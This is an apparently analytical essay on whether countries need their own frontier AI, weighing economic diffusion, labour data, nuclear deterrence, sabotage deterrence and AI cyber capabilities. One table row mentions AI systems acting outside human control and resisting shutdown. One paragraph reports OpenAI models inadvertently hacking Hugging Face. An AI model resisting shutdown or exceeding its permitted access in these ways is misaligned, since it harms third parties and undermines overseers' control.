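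Another objection is that the parties may prefer not to form a coalition at all, because it could split again. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can leave the other 25 behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that technology spreads. The leader has to make discoveries that others can copy, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. In Forethought's example, American companies would sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, because the AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, and most of those are outside America. The AI would show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. A single American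 supplier could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of it. In both cases the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid its own companies to make very profitable sales, and Chinese suppliers might take those customers. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and does not know whether any country would attempt this. The most likely such effort would be the United States and its allies extending today's chip export controls to leave authoritarian states behind. A middle power's fortunes would then depend more on which bloc it belonged to than on whether it had a frontier system.

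A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes the point about diffusion. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the AI research, no human employee will know the secrets, so there will be nobody to leak them and no job for a human spy to take. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could then outgrow the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is a good answer to worries about stolen research but a weaker one to the German factory example, where the knowledge spreads through sales.

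A single company could in theory do the same. Forethought estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of machinery would have to double its capital nine times to overtake everyone else. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson had estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and he thought the company would probably fail. He later considered it more plausible that the company would succeed if automated AI research had first made AI far more capable. The company's home government would then have as much reason for concern as any foreign government.

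### The historical case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers did not rise by inventing the most important technologies. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) opposes what he calls the leading-sector theory, which holds that the first country to dominate the new industries of its time gains a lead over its rivals. A review published by the IMF (2024) traces this theory to historians such as Paul Kennedy. Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied history for lessons about competition in AI, and that all the evidence from three industrial revolutions pointed to a very different explanation.

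Ding's alternative starts from general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that because nearly every part of the economy can use these technologies, they change the balance of power only after they have spread throughout it. That spread takes decades and depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different industries. In Ding's account of the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it spread machine-based manufacturing through more of its industry.

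Japan is the best case for Ding's theory. In the 1980s it excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, Ding argues that it didn't because American employers used computers across far more of the workforce, and the United States had enough software engineers and computer scientists to help them.

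Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI in *AGI is not a milestone*. They wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind in models, but that China was much further behind in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training. They consider this gap the real American advantage and think China cannot quickly close it. A lead of a few months in models matters little if adoption takes decades.

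They also doubt that AI will produce growth of 10% a year, because the slowest sector holds back the rest and they don't think a shortage of new findings is what limits science. They add that if steam power alone had been enough for an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

If Ding is right, a country can import its AI without losing anything essential, and would gain more from training its workers and digitizing its public services than from spending the same money on a frontier model. However, three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and a firm can lose access to a rented foreign AI service overnight, unlike a dynamo or computer it bought from abroad.

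### AI that does the work of adoption

Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, an AI system can help with its own adoption. It can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it might also train the staff and reorganize the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a central disagreement over how much this would speed adoption. Those who expect fast adoption, including Davidson, argue that automating even part of intellectual work would speed up the adoption of the rest, and that today's productivity figures are a poor guide to systems that can remove obstacles to their own use. Those who expect slow adoption argue that regulatory approval, legal liability, organizational change and infrastructure would cause delays however capable the AI was. According to the paper, the current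 evidence is mixed.

Both sides may be right about different parts of adoption. AI could replace many of the engineers who now adapt software to a hospital or a bank, but it would still need permission to treat patients, and a person or company would still have to accept liability when a loan decision goes wrong. Adoption would probably become much faster where a firm can reorganize work by itself, and stay slow where a regulator, a court or a union has a say.

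Faster adoption would help both the leading country and importers, so it would not necessarily favour the leader. The leader would gain more from a short lead, because the benefits would arrive before its rivals caught up. In Ding's theory, countries with many engineers have an advantage, but a country short of engineers could rent AI to do engineering work. This would reduce America's advantage over a middle power, provided the middle power could still buy good AI.

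### What happened in software

Programmers have used AI longer and more heavily than almost anyone else, so they provide the best early evidence. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

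The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product.

| What the developer produces | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from an agent working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 36% | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
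| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model of weak links. Each stage combines the output of the stage below, *U*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If *U* and *H* both start at 1, their estimates imply that a stage produces:

*Y* = (0.75*U*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

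If *U* grows without limit while people work no more than before, *Y* rises only to 1.59. After five such stages, unlimited free code would increase releases by only about 9%, roughly as much as autocomplete did.

The model is highly stylized, as its makers say, and it fits newer tools less well. Agents raised the number of changed files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, because they do some of the later work themselves. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over more stages. In the four app marketplaces they studied, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may be.

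In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study 802 developers at a business software firm that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to each developer's own use of AI, and their main estimate of that effect is a 46% increase. They regard the firm as an upper bound for what others can expect.

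Access to the tools was not enough to raise output. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Ding's argument and suggests that ministries and banks that run on old software may gain less from AI.

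But AI also removed an obstacle to its own adoption at the firm. Human reviewers could not keep up with the extra code, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The firm did not undo changes more often than before, although that is a crude measure of quality.

The same study gives some idea of what an importer might pay. The firm's monthly spending on one of its AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At the April rate, the tool costs more than $10,000 per developer a year. That is still far less than an engineer's salary, so a foreign firm with the same bill would keep most of the value of any real gain. But the payments are growing quickly, and they would be noticeable in the trade balance of a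 country that imported AI for every office job.

### Missing office jobs

If this mechanism is right, offices should also produce more with fewer people. American figures fit this so far. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that output in the main white-collar industries had kept growing since November 2022, while employment in those industries fell by 1.9% and other private employment rose by 4.1%.

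In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as explaining that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

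These figures don't show how many jobs AI has removed. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. White-collar employment also peaked in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, before firms could have made much use of it, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. The estimate depends heavily on its baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, assumes the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 had continued and finds a gap twice as large.

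The figures look similar in Sweden, which has no frontier AI company. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) uses trade union research on 369 occupations. It reports that registered unemployment rose by 45% in white-collar occupations between November 2022 and July 2026, and fell by 6% in blue-collar ones. Within white-collar occupations, unemployment rose by 47% in the group most exposed to AI and by 10% in a much less exposed group. Farrahi and Enfeldt stress that this is a correlation, because generative AI arrived at the same time as an economic downturn and tighter monetary policy.

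If AI does explain part of both declines, it has hurt office workers in Sweden, which imports AI, and also in the United States, despite American ownership of the leading companies. The two governments differ more in what they can tax. The United States can tax the AI companies' profits and use the money to support people who lose work. Sweden can tax Swedish firms that save money by using AI, but it has much less claim on the suppliers' profits. A frontier system of its own would help Sweden with this problem only if it earned enough to cover its cost.

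## Whether it would give a state a decisive military advantage

Losing a share of world output would weaken a country over years. The first premise also covers a faster and worse loss, in which a rival uses human-level AI to defeat the country or dictate terms to it. In the extreme case, the rival would have the decisive strategic advantage that Davidson considered in relation to economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

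An ordinary military lead is much less than a decisive advantage. It lets a state win more battles, or win them with fewer losses, but its rivals can still do enough damage to make a war not worth fighting. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its holder's situation, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an AI model would be decisive therefore depends on how well rivals can defend themselves as well as on the model's abilities.

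Even the atomic bomb may not have given the United States a decisive military advantage, though no other country had one for four years. People still disagree about whether the United States could have used that monopoly to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that it could have, by bombing Soviet cities before anyone else had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry, and that losing a few more cities would probably have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe.

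*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance", roughly superiority in every kind of conflict short of nuclear war, and a "strategic monopoly", which rivals could no longer resist even with nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is over whether a state could get from the first to the second.

### Five problems, and what ownership would do about them

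In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% in the field. His testimony covered five problems that he and Joel Predd had described in a RAND paper that February. A national frontier system would help much more with some of these problems than with others, though Mitre and Predd did not sort them by who owns the AI.

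| Problem | What it means | Would a national frontier system help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden breakthrough gives the first state to have it a large advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's ability to strike back in kind | Yes, if it came first or close behind |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes what wins wars, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide | Partly, since armed forces also have to adopt it |
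| Empowered nonexperts | AI coaches amateurs through making malware or weapons of mass destruction | Hardly, though control over releases would |
| Artificial entities | An AI acts outside human control and may resist being switched off | No, and the state's own system could be the one that does it |
| Instability | Fear of losing the race leads to arms build-ups or a pre-emptive attack | No, and one more contestant could make it worse |

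The military case for national AI therefore rests mainly on wonder weapons and systemic shifts. On systemic shifts, Mitre thinks military innovation has historically favoured states that are good at adopting a technology over those that invent it first, which is close to what Jeffrey Ding found about economies. An army needs AI that will keep working in a war, so it has good reason to want control over the copy it uses, but less reason to insist that the copy be the best in the world.

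Authority over AI companies matters more for limiting amateurs' access to weapons. A government can keep a dangerous model from the public by stopping its release, but only if the developer is under its authority. It can't recall a foreign model that people have already downloaded.

A small example of the problem of artificial entities occurred in July 2026, when models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Nobody had ordered an attack, so state ownership of OpenAI would have made little difference unless the state had supervised the models more closely.

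### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence, because people have predicted that each of them would revolutionize warfare.

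Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a small state can deter a large one. North Korea has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by either. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. Faster economic growth or better drones would therefore do little to help a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

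AI would change this only if it let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, and small chances of failure add up quickly. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, which leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives, and one submarine can destroy several cities.

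The attacker would not know these percentages either, because nobody can rehearse such a strike in the real world. Fearon thinks this limits what any AI could contribute. It might combine sensor data very well, but it would have no test results to show whether a plan with thousands of uncertain steps would work. The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys, or by tossing a coin in secret to decide where its forces go, which no AI could predict, however intelligent it was.

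Fearon expects a cyberattack on the rival's command systems to do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the systems recovered. States already isolate much of their nuclear systems from outside networks, and they could isolate them more thoroughly and authenticate orders with random codes on paper.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the objects a defender has to track. Even if missile defence became nearly perfect, a rival could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small devices into the other country in advance,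 as traffickers do with drugs. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that even if AI made it possible to detect submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon's one exception is that nuclear deterrence might fail if AI gave its owner reliable mind control over generals or whole populations, though he regards this as fanciful. He also objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit. If that were true, racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. This is a good argument against justifying national AI with the most extreme scenarios.

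### Where the argument leaves gaps

Fearon's reasoning applies to states with secure nuclear forces, but Germany, Japan and Canada have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American guarantee. He accepts that AI could help an early adopter take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. That advantage might not last. He guesses that once several states have the technology, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground.

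For a middle power, conventional war and cyberattack are better military reasons to want good AI than the fear that one state could use it to disarm the others. A frontier system would not replace the American security guarantee. If Germany doubted that guarantee, Fearon's argument implies that it should seek a nuclear deterrent, its own or another ally's, before building a bigger data centre.

The other gap is time, since navies take years to build submarines, whereas AI models have gained important abilities within months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that the speed at which a state with vastly better AI could develop and field new weapons would matter more than any single superweapon. A rival might then be preparing for a weapon that had already been replaced. Fearon answers that the attacker faces delays too. Even a brilliant design for a drone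 swarm needs factories, and an army has to make thousands of small decisions before it can use the swarm well. Economists have the same disagreement about adoption, but in the military case the slower side could lose a war.

He also concedes that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed, though not certain to. He doubts a leader would calmly plan one on that basis. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

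### The spread of mass-casualty weapons

Fearon worries more about what AI would let individuals and small groups do. If anyone could use it to design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he expects more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, since their enemies can retaliate and an epidemic could infect their own population. Threats of retaliation are much less effective against someone who has no territory to defend or does not expect to survive.

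The danger is plausible but unproven. Fearon cites a review that found experts divided over whether designing an effective pandemic pathogen is feasible. He also notes that producing and spreading a weapon on a large scale is difficult even for someone who knows how to make it, but a pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty.

He sees some hope in cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States and China might likewise agree to restrict AI's help with biological and chemical weapons. But biology has far more civilian uses than uranium enrichment. Wide access to AI could bring enormous medical benefits, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate research. He expects it to be even harder to cooperate against AI propaganda, which could further erode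 people's trust in one another.

Owning its own AI would do little to protect a country from engineered pathogens. It could use that AI to design vaccines, but it could also do so with rented AI, and a pathogen made with another country's model could still cross its border.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, argues that leaders act on what they believe a rival is about to gain. His argument holds even if Fearon is right. If a government expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless, it may attack while it still can, even if the expected weapon is technically impossible. It could bomb data centres and chip factories, cut their power, corrupt the models, or threaten and kill researchers. Mueller compares such a government with Japan's in 1941, which started a disastrous war because it thought the alternative was worse.

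This is the best reply to anyone who finds Fearon's analysis reassuring, but it does not make war likely. Mueller points out that states have deterred each other from major wars for most of the past 80 years, and he sees no clear reason why AI should end that unless leaders come to think AI makes the world much more dangerous. China's leaders might also be content to let American companies reach human-level AI first, spy on them, and then put the technology to better use. Mueller worries more about small covert attacks than about bombing, because the attacker may hope to go unidentified.

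He advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. American officials can't easily follow this advice, because AI companies make large promises to attract investment and get much more attention than officials do. The advice is also awkward for anyone who wants a national project, because a government that wins support for one by promising decisive superiority gives its rivals a reason to attack it.

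*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens on the way to human-level AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would involve making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

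Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the temptation to attack a source of stability, through an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They assume that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, since it could not trust the rival's promises to use it peacefully. Each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and each would hold back from seeking sole control because it knew the other could carry out the threat.

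The threat of sabotage is credible because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories also have weak security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable factories. The mildest forms of sabotage are espionage and covert tampering, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply. Physical attacks are among the most severe.

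Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under this proposal a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone. The main trigger would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". They also want the powers to discuss their red lines and to let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

The main criticism is that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether it is using a new training method. A state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but reply that this is true of any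 race to superintelligence. They propose more verification, which requires cooperation that a frightened rival might refuse, though they argue that rivals would force this cooperation by threatening sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks AI might improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They say that most projections put it at months to years.

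Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a different objection, about incentives. A state that stops its project loses the project, which is also what it loses if a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue. A simple model shows when this holds. Let *V* be what the state expects to gain from superintelligence, *p* the chance that a rival successfully sabotages it, and *C* any further harm that the state would suffer. Continuing is better than stopping if:

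(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*

If sabotage destroys only the project, *C* is zero and the state should continue unless failure is certain. If *C* is as large as *V*, the state should stop once the chance of sabotage passes one half. The deterrent therefore depends on threatening more than the data centre, which also makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state continues, because the state has to spend money on protection and has a reason to choose less alarming research methods.

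Other critics doubt that the situation will arise. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarizes the proposal, beginning with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain such a lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

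Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose one form of national control, an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. A middle power would be in a worse position. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is hard to cripple because it is large and varied, whereas a country that had put its entire national effort into one or two sites could lose it in a single attack.

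### Mythos and the search for software flaws

No existing model has given a state anything like a decisive advantage, but several have done things that armed forces and intelligence agencies value. An early example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in 2026. According to Anthropic, it could find vulnerabilities (mistakes in a program that let an outsider misuse it) in a very wide range of software and exploit them without human help. Turning a vulnerability into a working attack used to take a skilled specialist days or weeks, and a system that does it alone can examine many programs at once.

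Anthropic withheld the model from general release because attackers could have used this ability before defenders had repaired their software. A bank can use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems, while a criminal or a foreign agency can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Defenders benefit most if they have the model first and install repairs quickly, but hospitals and water companies are often slow to install them.

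In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used the model to attack cryptographic algorithms. They significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's researchers found a better attack on one of these shortened versions. Neither result affected systems in use.

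A competitor had comparable abilities within months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and easier, and that organizations had only months to prepare.

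This falls far short of the cyberattack described in Mitre's testimony, which would leave a rival unable to strike back. That attacker would need working exploits against all the right military systems at once, including many it could not reach or test beforehand. Each exploit also stops working when the defender fixes the flaw. These models plausibly offer a state a temporary advantage in espionage and sabotage. That is very useful to an intelligence agency, and governments excluded from the group of trusted testers have reason to resent it.

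### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same algorithm would not remove them. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

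The public had learned of the findings three days earlier, but with few details. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told those networks' operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials then confirmed that the discovery was real and affected cryptography in current use, according to a press report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

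The companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them completely. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. Those two families of methods secure most websites.

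The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. The findings are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, which found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough for the NSA to abandon the one it plans to use. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the new findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Experts quoted before the joint statement saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

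The findings still matter to states because encrypted messages can be stored now and decrypted later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting them to read once they have the means. Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years and replacing its encryption takes five. If a method of breaking the old encryption became available in ten years, it would expose everything the ministry had sent before the replacement. Migrating now would protect only future messages. A state that learned of a usable weakness before everyone else could secretly read its rivals' old messages, which would be a real advantage but far from enough to dominate the world.

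Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily informed the US government first, although it owned neither company. They had commercial as well as patriotic reasons to do so. Other governments had no assurance that they would be told early. Their main remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which are public and available to any country, even one without a frontier system. Both companies have brought forward their own migration to the first half of 2027.

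### Targeting in the Iran war

The clearest reported use of AI in a large war is in targeting. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

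One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

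If the reports about speed are right, AI has already given the United States a substantial advantage over a country without nuclear weapons. But the advantage also depended on aircraft, missiles and intelligence that few countries have, so a country with an equally good model and a small air force could not have fought that campaign. Finding targets faster also doesn't help if the information about them is out of date.

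### One threshold or several

These abilities arrived at different times. Maven was helping to select targets in February, while the two companies announced the new weaknesses in working cryptography only in December. The effect of one ability depends on how fast organizations repair software, that of another on how soon they replace old encryption, and that of the third on how many missiles an air force has. A defence ministry that waited for AGI, whose threshold Mitre and Predd call "unknown, potentially unknowable", would have missed all three.

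Advances in these fields are not wholly independent, however. Companies train general models, and the programming and mathematical skills that help a model prove theorems also help it find flaws in software and ciphers, so progress in one field is a warning of progress in the others. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and they pointed out that not all the laboratories are American. So far, these advances look like a series of short leads in particular fields.

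Automated AI research could change that, because one country might gain new abilities in cyberattack, sensor analysis and weapon design within weeks of one another, before anyone else could copy them. The defenders Fearon describes would then have to add decoys, isolate their networks and hide their submarines against several new threats at once. They would probably still have some weapons that an attacker could not be sure of finding, but they would have much less time to become confident of that.

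## Whether the strongest systems would stay with a few countries and companies

Even if AI becomes decisive for wealth and security, a state can do without its own frontier system as long as it can soon get something nearly as good from elsewhere. The second premise is that it cannot get such a substitute. This premise includes one claim about countries and another about companies, which need separate evidence because a country can keep its lead while the companies inside it overtake one another every few weeks.

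### Eight possible worlds

In January 2026, Foreign Affairs published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government. The article describes eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. The questions are whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate.

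| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Something like an arms race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top, and other countries uneasy |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation, with resilience more useful than containment |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
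| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation, with lower stakes |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | A race to spread each side's systems abroad |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | AI much like earlier technologies, with open models dominant |

Sullivan and Feldman wrote for the US government, but for a government such as Germany's or Canada's, the column on catching up matters most. In worlds 3, 4, 7 and 8, such a government could choose between suppliers or run its own copy. In world 2, it would depend on American goodwill, and Sullivan and Feldman expect the United States to extend access selectively, to allies and partners. In world 1, the United States might have to decide whether to stop others from reaching the same ability.

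The three questions affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they note that American export controls can make catching up harder. They also think even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence. So a government cannot determine which world it is in from a measured lag of a few months alone.

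*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a July 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures, with particular attention to how centralized development is. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) summarizes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States while other countries trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development. Decentralized development can therefore mean two great powers instead of one, which would give Germany or Canada a second supplier but no say in how the systems are developed.

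In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations calls today's AI world bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. Segal thinks middle powers may never catch up if developing models continues to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI systems can speed up the development of their successors.

### What concentrates capability

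Compute is the hardest input to copy. A rival can learn a training method from a published paper, but it still needs the chips. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%, according to Segal. The gap between individual sites can be even wider. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

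AI capability is concentrated more in companies than in governments because companies attract more of the funding. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies also hold most of the knowledge of how to build these models and of their strengths and weaknesses.

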